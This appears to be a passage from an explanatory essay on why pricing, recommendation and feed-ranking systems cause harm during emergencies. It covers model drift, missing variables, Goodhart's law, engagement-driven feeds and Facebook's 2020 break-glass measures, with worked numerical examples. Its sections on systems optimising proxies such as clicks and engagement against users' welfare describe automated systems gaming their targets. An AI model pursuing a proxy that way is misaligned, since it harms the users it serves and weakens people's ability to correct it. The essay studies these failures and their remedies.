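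More frequent retraining doesn't prevent the initial failure. In *ELBO_TDS*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) followed a shopping recommender hour by hour through a major sale. The AUC of a model that kept training on the latest data dropped sharply when the sale began. They warn that such models can adapt too much to patterns that soon pass. They trained another model on slightly altered copies of past records, so that it would rely less on details that fluctuate. Its AUC fell less and recovered faster. Because the alterations stayed within a realistic range, this method should help more with an unusually large sale than with behaviour that nobody has seen before.

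### Reweighting

If only the mix of customers has changed, a company can keep its old records and count some of them more heavily. The standard weight for a record with inputs x is

weight = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If solo travellers made up 20% of the old bookings and make up 60% of the new ones, each old record of a solo traveller counts three times, and every other record counts half. This reweighting requires no new purchase data, so it can begin once there are enough new bookings to estimate the mix, perhaps within hours on a busy site. It doesn't help if solo travellers have started to behave differently, and it can't give weight to kinds of customer missing from the old data.

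Huang and colleagues used a different kind of reweighting for sales promotions on Fliggy. During a promotion, their model learned less from clicks and purchases far from a customer's usual interests. This raised the AUC from 0.8051 to 0.8127 but made the model slightly worse at finding purchases in categories new to the customer. That is a serious drawback in an emergency, when learning unfamiliar behaviour matters most.

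Recent data also make some future buyers look like lost sales. Someone who looked at a hotel ten minutes ago without booking may still book tomorrow, but until then the record shows no purchase. A model that gives extra weight to the latest hour may therefore underestimate how many people will buy.

### Separate crisis models

The pandemic changed how far ahead people booked on Airbnb, and the old pattern had still not returned by late 2022. Harrison Katz, who leads a data science team there, writes in *When history fails you, borrow from geography* that after such a shock an old model "fails confidently", giving narrow ranges around a wrong prediction.

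Katz's *What COVID did to our forecasting models* describes a model that treats a shock as a gradual move from one booking pattern to another, and estimates the direction, size and speed of the move. Forecasters often give a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Katz reports that the ordinary model's ranges did so only about 54% of the time, compared with about 71% when the pandemic months were simply marked as unusual and almost exactly 80% for the new model. But the new model needed several months of data from after the shock, so the comparison could only begin in July 2020.

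A new model can also succeed where retraining fails. Katz's *How we knew COVID was over* describes how the company had based its forecasts for different destinations partly on markets that used to move together. When those markets recovered at different speeds, retraining left the error at about three times its earlier level. Changing the model so that each market's forecast drew on places with a similar recovery cut that error by more than half.

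Building a new model makes sense only if the benefit lasts. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, proposes replacing a model's structure when

q × K × c > cost of replacement

where q is the probability that the present model is seriously wrong, K is the number of future periods in which the error would matter, and c is the avoidable loss per period. With a 20% probability, ten weeks and 10,000 dollars a week, the replacement is worth up to 20,000 dollars. For an emergency that lasts one evening, K is so small that starting a new model that night would rarely pay. In a test on 47,982 monthly data series, most of them presumably from ordinary times, reconsidering the structure at every review brought little benefit over a cheap fixed schedule.

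Forecasts can also fail after a crisis if the assumptions made for it are left in place. Airbnb kept a cancellation assumption from the worst of the pandemic after customers' behavior had returned to normal, and its forecasts kept missing in the same direction until someone found the cause.

### Rules set by hand

Instacart's model estimates the probability that each item is in stock, and the app offers the item only if that probability reaches a threshold. During a rush on flour, staff can raise the threshold from, say, 40% to 70% for one product category or one chain of shops without retraining the model. Instacart adopted adjustable thresholds because its models were "sluggish" and needed many observations before they adapted. However, a high threshold hides some flour that is in stock, and the model doesn't determine how high the threshold should be.

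Shops can also limit how many packs each customer may buy. Adulyasak and colleagues recommend doing this early, while there is still stock to share out. They also recommend using software to spot unusual sales in a few shops where panic buying tends to start. In an earlier study using data from 42 stores, some of the same researchers estimated that such a tool could increase customers' access to essential products by about 57%.

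### When there are only minutes

Even companies with a great deal of data have little from any particular few minutes. Instacart's shoppers scan millions of items a day. The company has since rebuilt its system to combine long-term patterns, recent trends and the latest report from the shelf, but Instacart says only about 1% of items have a report from the previous ten hours, the limit for real-time predictions.

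Ride-hailing apps get their results sooner, because riders accept or reject a fare almost at once. If the system predicts that half of riders will accept a doubled fare and 90 of the first 100 do, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, since the standard error is only 5 points. A simple alarm could detect a gap that large within one five-minute update. But a hundred riders are too few to relearn demand for every street and hour, and their answers don't show whether they are leaving a concert or running from an attack. A rule prepared in advance could take effect immediately if a person or an automated system recognises the emergency.

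Most of the other remedies are far slower. Even with the data ready, Fliggy's model takes 83 minutes to train, while the London Bridge attack was over within eight minutes of the first emergency call.

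## Why do harmful outputs appear even when the predictions are right?

The airline's model failed because its predictions had gone wrong, and newer data could in principle fix it. But an accurate system can also do harm. Facebook's software may have correctly predicted that militia followers would click on adverts for holsters, and a pricing system may correctly predict how many frightened people will pay double. The simplest explanation is that the system lacks a fact that should change its output.

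### The missing variable

A pricing system chooses a fare multiplier using only the information it receives, such as 200 requests, 50 free cars and the time of night. That information doesn't include whether there is an emergency. If a concert ending and an attack produce identical inputs, the system must set the same multiplier for both, however much data its designers used to develop it.

Suppose the company would, on reflection, want a multiplier of 2.5 after a concert and 1 after an attack. One in a thousand nights with this x is an attack, and the designers tune the system to minimise its average squared error. The best single multiplier is then

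m = 0.999 × 2.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 2.4985

A ride that normally costs $20 costs $49.97 on both nights, which is almost exactly right after the concert and about $30 too much after the attack. If the designers weighted errors during attacks a thousand times more heavily, the best multiplier would fall to about 1.75, which is too low for the concert and still too high for the attack.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves a general version of this argument. A rule can always act acceptably only if, for every observation x, all the situations that could have produced it share at least one acceptable action. If k situations look alike and no two share an acceptable action, even the best random guess succeeds only one time in k. Heng also gave a language model 40 tasks about a shared setting that several teams kept changing. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last change. When Heng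 hid that change, longer reasoning, voting and reviewer roles produced only 12 to 17 correct answers, no better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact restored the score to 40.

The theorem is also a reason to look for an action that is acceptable in both situations. If the company would accept any multiplier from 1.8 to 3 after a concert and anything up to 2 after an attack, a multiplier of 2 is acceptable on both nights, so nobody has to detect the emergency. Eric Meyer's suggestion that Facebook ask before showing a photograph works the same way, because asking suits both bereaved users and everyone else.

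To avoid harmful recommendations, a system may need information about the user's vulnerability. *First, do no harm* (2026) simulates a recommender that receives a score for this vulnerability. As the score rises from 0 to 1, items with high therapeutic value go from about 55% of recommendations to nearly 95%, and harmful items disappear. The system also becomes slightly worse at predicting what the user would have chosen. A real feed would have to estimate the score, which the simulation provides.

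A company may also have the relevant information but not use it. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) show in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that common engineering practices, such as building a system in separate modules, can make the system ignore features that the company has recorded. Something similar can happen between departments if security staff know about an attack but the pricing software has no input for it.

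Ordinary testing gives designers little reason to close the gap. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that a system with good average results must track the distinctions that matter in its tests, but no such proof covers distinctions the tests leave out. In the fare example, the average squared error is only about 0.002, even though the fare after an attack is two and a half times what the company would want.

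### How prices and clicks come apart from welfare

Telling a system about an emergency achieves little if it goes on maximising the same target. A price directs scarce goods to the people who need them most only when need, and not income, explains most of the difference in what people will pay. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, worked out when that holds. In his model, a person's demand at price p is

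demand = A − Bλp + ε

where ε is how far the person's need is above or below average, λ is how much an extra dollar matters to them (more if they are poor), and A and B are constants. Weitzman took a fixed supply and compared selling it at the market-clearing price with giving everyone an equal share. The better method is the one that comes closer to what people would buy if they all had the same income. On that measure,

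advantage of pricing = Var(ε) − B²p² × Var(λ)

The first term is the variation in need, and the second is the distortion from unequal incomes. Let B be 1 and Var(λ) be 0.25. On a concert night, needs vary widely, so let Var(ε) be 4 and the price 2. The advantage is 4 − 1 = 3, and pricing does better than equal shares. In an evacuation, almost everyone needs to leave, so let Var(ε) be 1 and the price 5. The advantage is then 1 − 6.25 = −5.25, and equal shares do better. Fear raises everyone's demand together, which pushes up the price without showing who is in most danger.

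Nobody can divide a car into equal shares, so a lottery is the nearest equivalent. The model also assumes a fixed supply, which fits a police cordon better than open roads. The case for pricing becomes somewhat stronger if the emergency makes needs more unequal, for example because a few people cannot walk.

Clicks can similarly reflect alarm. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 randomised trials of headlines from the website Upworthy and found that negative words attracted more clicks. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) describes a survey about the Islamic State's beheading videos of 2014. People who had watched at least part of one reported more fear of future terrorism, and more violence in their own past, than people who hadn't. A feed that treats watching as a sign of interest will show these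 people more of what frightens them.

A platform can make this mistake even if it aims only to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares it to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, a deliberate part of the user eventually has enough, but after each post an impulsive part goes on to the next with probability p. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted posts.

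Suppose a user wants five posts on average, each worth 2 units, and reading any post takes 1 unit of time. Let p be the chance that a user who wants to stop reads another post anyway. If p is 0.5, the user reads six posts and gains 10 − 6 = 4 units. If more gripping posts raise p to 0.8, the user reads nine and gains only 1. The platform records half again as much engagement, while the user's benefit falls by three-quarters. At p = 0.9 the user would read 14 posts and lose 4 units, so a user who foresees this stops visiting. Kleinberg and his co-authors don't conclude that all engagement is bad. Someone who keeps opening flood warnings, for example, may well want more of them.

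### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The *regressional* kind affects every imperfect measure. The measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also tends to select large errors. Suppose usefulness and luck (a striking photograph, say) contribute equally to the variation in clicks on posts about a flood. A post that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points more useful. If luck contributes three times as much as usefulness in the confusion of the first hour, the post is on average only 2.5 points more useful.

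The *extremal* kind appears when a measure reaches values, or is used in conditions, outside those in which anyone checked it. One example is a fare of five times normal behind a police cordon. Willingness to pay partly reflects need at everyday fares, but at five times the fare it may depend mostly on wealth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

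*Causal* failures come from the system's own actions. After the Southport attack, TikTok suggested a search for a false name. Some people presumably searched for the name because TikTok suggested it, so the number of searches then partly reflected TikTok's own influence.

In the *adversarial* kind, other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as 4chan users did when they filled a data void with an innocent man's name. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate term, cobra effects, for cases in which a reward creates the behaviour. The term comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money.

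El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a measure too far can be merely useless or do harm, depending on how often the measure and the goal differ enormously. They differ this much when millions of people click on a false accusation during a riot.

### Engagement compared with what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

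| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Twitter had found in its own trials that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. The ranked feed therefore met its target, but participants valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

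Milli and her co-authors built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant said they most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and hostile than those in Twitter's feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, and ranking by them during a riot might push down a police denial that many readers would rather not see. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study did not look at emergencies.

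A later study of 715 American users of X suggests that replies are part of the cause. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with users' stated values were more likely to reach their For You feed than posts that matched them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disliked, and the algorithm seemed to learn a great deal from those replies, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company had known about the problem. In July 2026, X multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, which Bier said had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but if he is right, changing the algorithm's target reduced ragebait in a way that better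 predictions would not have.

### Feedback, exploitation and delay

A system's outputs can also become its next inputs. Suppose a rumour has 60 clicks and a correction has 40, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. For every 1,000 people, the feed shows the item with more clicks to 800 and the other to 200. After the first 1,000 people, the totals are 140 and 60, and after the next 1,000 they are 220 and 80. The rumour's share of clicks rises from 60% to 73%, even though readers find the two equally interesting and the system's prediction of 10% is correct throughout. Ranking items by clicks per view would break this loop. Amazon sellers' repricing rules can form a similar loop when each seller's new price is an input to the other's rule.

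Some feedback loops involve people's emotions. *Cross-Lagged Analysis of COVID-19-Related Worry and Media Consumption* reports that, over 21 days, following more pandemic news predicted more worry the next day, and more worry predicted following more news the day after. Holman and colleagues found the same cycle from one tragedy to the next. These findings are correlations, but a feed that responds to each extra click would strengthen any such cycle.

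Crises attract people who want to exploit these systems, because the public focuses on a few search terms or products before anyone has checked the claims or restocked the goods. During wars, people share graphic pictures with false descriptions to win sympathy. On Amazon, the sellers who raised mask prices most were newcomers with little reputation to lose. Both groups could exploit the systems without breaking into them, because the systems already rewarded what they supplied.

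The harm then grows until a person steps in. If a rumour's views double every ten minutes, it has four times as many after 20 minutes and 32 times as many after 50, which is roughly how long surge pricing lasted near London Bridge. Accurate predictions can make the delay longer, because an alarm that compares forecasts with results doesn't go off and the company's own figures show plenty of clicks or sales.

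*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for letting people intervene. When a target leaves out some of what people value and resources are limited, maximising it indefinitely can, under certain conditions, make people's overall welfare arbitrarily low. Letting people revise the target along the way can lead to better results.

### Rival explanations

Users may seek out alarming material themselves. People who identify with the victims often follow the coverage closely, and some feel a duty to witness what happened. Milli and colleagues cite research finding that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links. If demand explained everything, changing the ranking would either barely change what people saw or make them enjoy the feed less.

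Experiments in ordinary times suggest that user demand doesn't fully explain harmful feeds. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week trial that randomly assigned people to an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that demoted toxic posts and extremely prolific users. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that changing how much partisan hostility 1,256 users of X saw over ten days shifted their feelings about the opposing party by two points on a 100-point scale. So ranking matters, though this effect was small. Demand for harmful posts may be much stronger after an attack. To find out, a platform would have to vary the ranking at random during an emergency and ask people a week later which posts they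 were glad to have seen.

A high price in an emergency is weak evidence of a fault in the software, because the main alternative explanation is scarcity. An auctioneer with no software would also charge more for the last cars out of a district. Holding prices down causes problems too. In February 1974, the United States was 9% short of petrol and had a national price ceiling. Stations in some states rationed fuel while those in others did not. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (2026) argues that this happened because prices could not rise to draw fuel to where it was scarcest.

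Comparing sellers who use automated pricing with sellers who don't, during the same shortage, would show how much the software adds to prices. If prices keep rising while stock and demand stay the same, scarcity cannot be the reason. Even when scarcity fully explains a fare, there is still the question of who should get the last available cars.

Critics may also notice only the failures. Most of the attacks and storms in the record are there because somebody complained, and news stories rarely cover a surge fare that got people home. Ten scandals could come from 20 emergencies or from 2,000, which would mean a failure rate of 50% or 0.5%. To find the rate, researchers would need an independent list of emergencies, drawn from police records or storm warnings, for example, and the systems' outputs for each one and for similar ordinary nights. Only the companies have logs of those outputs. This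 is a strong objection to any claim about how common the failures are, and so about how much a safeguard is worth. It does not affect the missing-variable argument, which concerns what a rule must do when two situations look the same.

### Causes and remedies

Several causes often combine, and the evidence for some cases is thin, so the table gives the likeliest main cause of each.

| Case | Likeliest main cause | Remedy that the cause calls for |
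|---|---|---|
| Surge fares in Sydney and London | Missing variable, then human delay | Tell the system about the emergency, or set a cap that suits both kinds of night |
| Very high fares behind a cordon | Willingness to pay reflects fear and wealth | Share out rides by need or by lottery |
| Repricing rules that push each other up | Feedback | Low price ceilings, and rules that don't follow another follower |
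| Mask prices from new Amazon sellers | Exploitation | Tie newcomers' prices to those of established sellers |
| False Southport name in search suggestions | Search counts stand in for what people want to know | Withhold suggestions about a suspect until a reliable source confirms them |
| 4chan threads in Google's news panel | Exploitation of a data void | Require a trustworthy source, or show nothing |
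| Holster adverts around the Capitol riot | Right prediction, wrong target | Suspend the product category for a time |
| Adverts blocked beside coronavirus news | A listed word stands in for unsuitable content | Judge the whole page, and give listed words an expiry date |
| Baby adverts after a stillbirth | Missing variable | Let the person stop the adverts everywhere with one request |
| The airline's model for add-ons | Wrong prediction | Retrain, reweight or replace the model |

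## What do emergency changes to a feed achieve, and what do they cost?

A platform's staff can apply some of these remedies to a feed within hours. Before the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, Facebook prepared 63 break-glass measures, which are temporary changes to what its software ranks, recommends or allows. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack, describes these measures using internal company documents. An election is an easier case than a shooting because the platform knows the date in advance, but this is the best documented case.

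### The tools

Facebook's measures included the following:

- Demote a post in proportion to the chance that it broke the rules. If the software thought a post was 10% likely to be hate speech, the feed demoted it by 10%.
- Demote news publishers that Facebook's own quality score rated as unreliable, and promote those it rated highly.
- Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites.
- Stop recommending political groups, and any group less than 21 days old.
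- Freeze comments in groups where many comments were hateful or incited violence.
- Let each user invite only 100 people a day to a group. The earlier limit may have been as high as 2,250.

Facebook preferred demoting posts to removing them because its software was poor at recognising hate speech. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flags. Facebook required 95% precision for automatic removal, and at that level recall was about 1%. Raising recall to 10% meant letting precision fall below 25%.

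Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts. At the strict setting, the software catches about ten and wrongly flags perhaps one other post. To catch 100, it has to flag more than 400 posts, over 300 of which aren't hateful. Few people would accept wrongly removing 300 posts, but demoting them slightly does less damage to each one.

Facebook could apply the rule on new groups without judging their content, which mattered because its software could not reliably identify political groups until they were two or three weeks old. The first "Stop the Steal" group, which Trump's supporters created on 4 November to dispute the result, had 361,292 members when Facebook removed it after 22 hours and 23 minutes. Many similar groups followed. Facebook lowered the invitation limit to 30 a day, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), but the groups still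 grew substantially. About 0.3% of their members sent 30% of the invitations, and some used several accounts to get around the limit.

### Withdrawal in December and return in January

By early December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels, and the company began to switch off the emergency changes.

| Measure | Switched on | Switched off | After 6 January 2021 |
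|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts likely to incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | On again until 25 January |
| Freeze comments in hateful groups | Late October | 1 December | On again until 29 January |
| Slow links to unfamiliar sites | 9 October | 10 December | No return listed |
| Demote users who repeatedly share false posts | 5 November | 3 December | On again from 14 to 29 January |
| Demote unreliable news and promote reliable news | 7 November | 10 December | On again from 13 January to 16 February |
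| Limit group invitations | Mid-October | 16 December | On again, then withdrawn |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Never | Became permanent |

The dates come from the committee's draft, which says Facebook withdrew at least 34 of the 63 measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gives a lower number, up to 22, from an internal spreadsheet. The sources also disagree about whether Facebook kept its limits on invitations. Michigan Public reported that it did.

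Facebook mistakenly switched off three measures too early, including the freeze on comments. It left them off because, in the words of internal messages, the error was "not likely to be obvious" and fixing it wasn't "worth the risk".

Rioters entered the Capitol just after 2 pm on 6 January. Managers approved further measures at emergency meetings later that day, according to Fortune (2021), and staff spent several days restoring others. The news ranking did not change back until a week after the riot. These measures may have had some effect in the following weeks, but they came too late to affect who went to Washington.

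Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked many of the documents, thought the company had removed its protections too soon. Rosen (2021), replying for Facebook in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, said the company had switched some off gradually as warning signs faded, had kept many until the inauguration, and could not be blamed for what rioters did. The dates at least partly support the first two claims. They also show that several of the strongest measures were off by mid-December, when Trump's supporters began planning for 6 January.

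Nobody can tell whether leaving the measures on would have prevented the attack. Stop the Steal groups had grown quickly in November, while most of the measures were running. Facebook had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen, and it acted against only 43 of the 321 groups it reviewed that month. The committee's staff concluded that weak and inconsistent rules contributed more to the attack than recommendation algorithms did.

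### What the companies measured

Facebook's own figures are less impressive than they look. In one internal update, the company credited the demotion of users who repeatedly shared false posts with cutting views of misinformation in groups by roughly 42%. The drop came in late September, but the list of emergency measures dates that demotion from 5 November, so the figure may describe an earlier version. The company also reported in the update that misinformation's *share* of group views stayed flat. If so, views of everything else in groups must have fallen by about as much, which a measure aimed at false posts should not cause.

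Other effects were smaller. Facebook had been boosting posts in the feed from groups it considered too risky to recommend, and removing that boost cut views of misinformation and other violations by 4.4%. The limit on invitations reduced accepted invitations by 16 to 29%, but people joined only 3 to 5% fewer groups, presumably because they found groups in other ways. Facebook's analysts found no statistically significant change in the later outcomes they cared about most.

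Twitter estimated that demoting tweets and hashtags it had labelled as misleading cut their views by 40% in election week and about 80% by mid-December. This shows that demotion works on posts a company has already identified, but Twitter took a median of 2 hours and 28 minutes to label a tweet.

### A 24% fall in views of untrustworthy news

The best outside measurement covers news links on Facebook. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a Meta dataset that counts how often users saw each link. They kept links shared at least 100 times and sorted more than a thousand news sources by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy. They classed sources rated "mixed" or lower for factual reporting as untrustworthy. Ratings from a second organisation, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

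From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than before. For example, a 10% share would have fallen to about 7.6%.

Those dates only loosely match the dates of the break-glass measures. Facebook's reranking of news ran for 69 of the 126 days in that period, with a gap of more than a month in the middle. Something else probably contributed, such as the other measures or a change in what people read after the election. Bagchi and colleagues therefore call the effect only likely. They also had no comparison group of users without the measures.

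Research on individual posts also points to a large effect. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced how posts spread between July 2020 and February 2021. According to the 2025 version of Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, views of widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the election. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that the drop was unlikely to have happened by itself, but that Facebook had "pulled many switches" and nobody could say which one mattered.

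The two studies give different dates for the main fall, perhaps because one counted links to unreliable websites and the other counted individual posts that fact-checkers had examined. The second study would miss any false post that fact-checkers had not examined.

### The experiment that ran at the same time

During the same months, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues gave some randomly chosen Facebook users a chronological feed and left others with the ranked one. Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of what participants saw on Facebook, and the chronological feed raised the amount by 68.8%, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). That is about 26 posts per thousand in the ranked feed and 44 in the chronological one.

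Some readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues objected that the 63 emergency measures had partly shaped the ranked feed in the experiment, and that the published study had not mentioned them.

Random assignment partly answers this objection, because both groups used Facebook in the same months and the comparison is therefore fair for the ranking in use then. Guess and colleagues had also warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. That warning covers the problem in principle, but readers could not have judged how much it mattered without knowing that the ranking had changed halfway through.

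The following estimate of how much it mattered combines the two teams' figures, and neither team published it. Set the amount of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed at 100. The ranked feed then had 59.1. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the figure without them would have been

59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8

and the gap would have been about 22%, not 40.9%. If the measures only took effect on 3 November, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The ranked feed's average was then (40 + 51 × 0.76)/91, or 0.866, of what it would otherwise have been:

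59.1 / 0.866 = 68.2

That makes the gap about 32%. Counting only the 34 days when the news reranking was on gives about 35%.

In all three cases, the ranked feed still has less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The estimate assumes that the measures caused the whole 24% fall, that posts in general followed the same pattern as news links, that participants saw similar amounts each day, and that the measures did not affect the chronological feed. The last assumption is doubtful. If users with ranked feeds saw fewer unreliable posts, they probably shared fewer with friends who had chronological feeds, and the true gap without the measures would be larger than estimated. But false stories may also have surged after the election and hidden part of the measures' effect, which would make the gap smaller.

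These studies measured what people saw. Changing the feed for three months did not noticeably affect participants' political attitudes, and none of the experiments tested whether such changes prevent violence.

### Less time on the site, and less news

A platform also gives up some of its users' time when it switches to a chronological feed. In the experiments, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). The chronological feed also cut uncivil posts by 43%. Switching to it in an emergency would probably mean fewer insults but more unreliable sources.

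In a companion experiment, removing all reshared posts cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and time on the site by only about 5%. But political news fell by more than half, and participants knew less about current events afterwards. Reliable sources depend on resharing even more than unreliable ones do. During a flood or an attack, removing reshares could keep an official warning from people who don't follow the agency that issued it.

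Concern about user activity influenced Facebook's choices. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, at first resisted strong demotion of content that probably broke the rules because it might reduce "meaningful social interactions", a measure of engagement. He later allowed it for emergencies. In February 2021, weeks after the riot, the growth team "urgently" asked to end all emergency limits on groups.

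### Posts that the measures bury by mistake

Facebook can limit the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone through a chain of two or more people who shared them. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist estimated that controls on these posts would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and halve the number of photos spreading it. But the controls demote all deep reshares equally, including true reports and appeals for blood donors. A Facebook spokesman said the company used the measure "sparingly" for this reason.

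Rating sources can shut out sites that nobody has assessed. Facebook excluded pages with a low quality score from some recommendations, and also pages with no score, which may include a new local news site or a blog by residents of a flooded town. Slowing links to unfamiliar websites has the same drawback. Both measures make it harder to fill a data void with invented stories, but they also hold back honest early reports from new or little-known sites.

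In March 2020, Facebook's spam filter removed links to genuine news articles about the coronavirus. The company blamed a bug and said it was unrelated to recent changes to its moderation staff. Facebook restored the posts, but readers had lost access to them in the week when much of the United States was closing schools and offices.

### Automation in March 2020

When offices closed, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter sent many human moderators home, relied much more on software to remove content, and warned that it would make more mistakes. YouTube then removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from about 6.1 million in the previous quarter.

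YouTube said it had knowingly accepted more wrongful removals to miss fewer harmful videos. The number of appeals and the share that succeeded both roughly doubled, so YouTube restored about four times as many videos. Around half of the appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all removals, because fewer than 3% were appealed and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. By September, YouTube was giving more of the review work back to people.

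A break-glass measure that removes posts at a lower level of confidence involves the same tradeoff. Rosen lists such a measure among those Facebook used in 2020, and says the software acted on posts before any employee had looked at them. Demoting posts avoids removing them, but it can hide mistakes. People can appeal when their video is removed, but they may never find out why a post reached only a tenth of its usual audience.

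### YouTube's promotion of established news

YouTube promoted reliable sources as well as removing bad ones. After false videos about the Las Vegas shooting appeared in its search results in October 2017, it changed search to favour established news organisations. It also added rows of their videos, called "Top News" in search and "Breaking News" on the homepage.

Four months after the change to search, a "crisis actor" video about Parkland still reached viewers through YouTube's Trending page. In July 2018 YouTube announced that searches on a developing story would also show short previews of written articles, with a reminder that the facts might change. Journalists usually publish text before video, so article previews can fill a data void sooner than better ranking of videos could.

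In December 2019 YouTube reported that viewing of authoritative news channels had grown by 60% that year. This is weak evidence that the ranking changes worked, because interest in the news may also have grown and YouTube published no comparison with users who lacked the new features. Promotion within YouTube also has little effect on what people do elsewhere. In late 2020, users of Facebook, Twitter and Reddit shared many YouTube videos that falsely alleged election fraud, whether or not YouTube's software was recommending them.

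### Secrecy

A platform has some reason to keep emergency measures quiet, since organisers who know the limit on invitations can plan around it. Stop the Steal organisers avoided detection by choosing their words carefully and using posts that vanish after a day. But if the measures are secret, users cannot tell why a feed has changed, and researchers may not know that the system they are studying has changed.

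Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as scientists do with their experiments. A company that knew researchers were watching could adjust its ranking to look better. Nobody has shown that Facebook did so in 2020, when it had another obvious reason to change the feed. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that the undisclosed measures nevertheless raise fundamental doubts about data from academics' studies with Meta. For the chronological-feed experiment, "fundamental" seems too strong, because the estimates above reduce the gap without reversing it. Publishing the dates and settings of emergency measures afterwards would let researchers check, and would give organisers little help in evading the next ones.

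### Should the measures be permanent?

Some Facebook employees wanted to keep the version of the feed that promoted reliable news, which they called the "nicer news feed". According to press reports collected in Accountable Tech's *What's worse than an insurrection?*, a spokesman said the change had always been temporary. Bagchi and colleagues also suggest keeping such ranking in place outside election periods.

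Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri, who study how technology affects conflict, argued in 2023 that platforms should design everyday ranking so that it doesn't escalate conflict. They said that removing individual posts doesn't address most of what divides people. On this view, a platform that waits for violence before changing the feed has left the cause in place for months.

Facebook answered that the measures suppress harmless posts and suit only emergencies in which its normal systems cannot cope. This is a good argument against permanently limiting every reshare, but a much weaker one against permanently ending recommendations of political groups. Groups that Facebook later removed for breaking the rules accounted for 14.6% of views of political group recommendations, compared with 0.8% of views of other group recommendations. Without the recommendations, people could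 still search for political groups and join them. Facebook did permanently stop recommending political groups, and it kept demoting probable hate speech, though less strongly.

Whether a platform should leave a measure on all year or turn it on only in emergencies depends partly on how quickly its staff react. Suppose a measure does 1 unit of harm per ordinary day by wrongly burying posts, and could prevent 200 units in each of five emergencies a year if it were on from the start. Leaving it on all year does about 360 units of harm on ordinary days. If staff would otherwise turn it on after half of the preventable harm had happened, leaving it on prevents an extra 5 × 100 = 500 units, so the permanent measure is better. If they would turn it on after only a tenth had happened, leaving it on prevents just 100 extra units, and a temporary measure is better. No platform has published the figures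 needed to calculate the real values, but the example shows why the answer can differ between measures, and between fast and slow companies.

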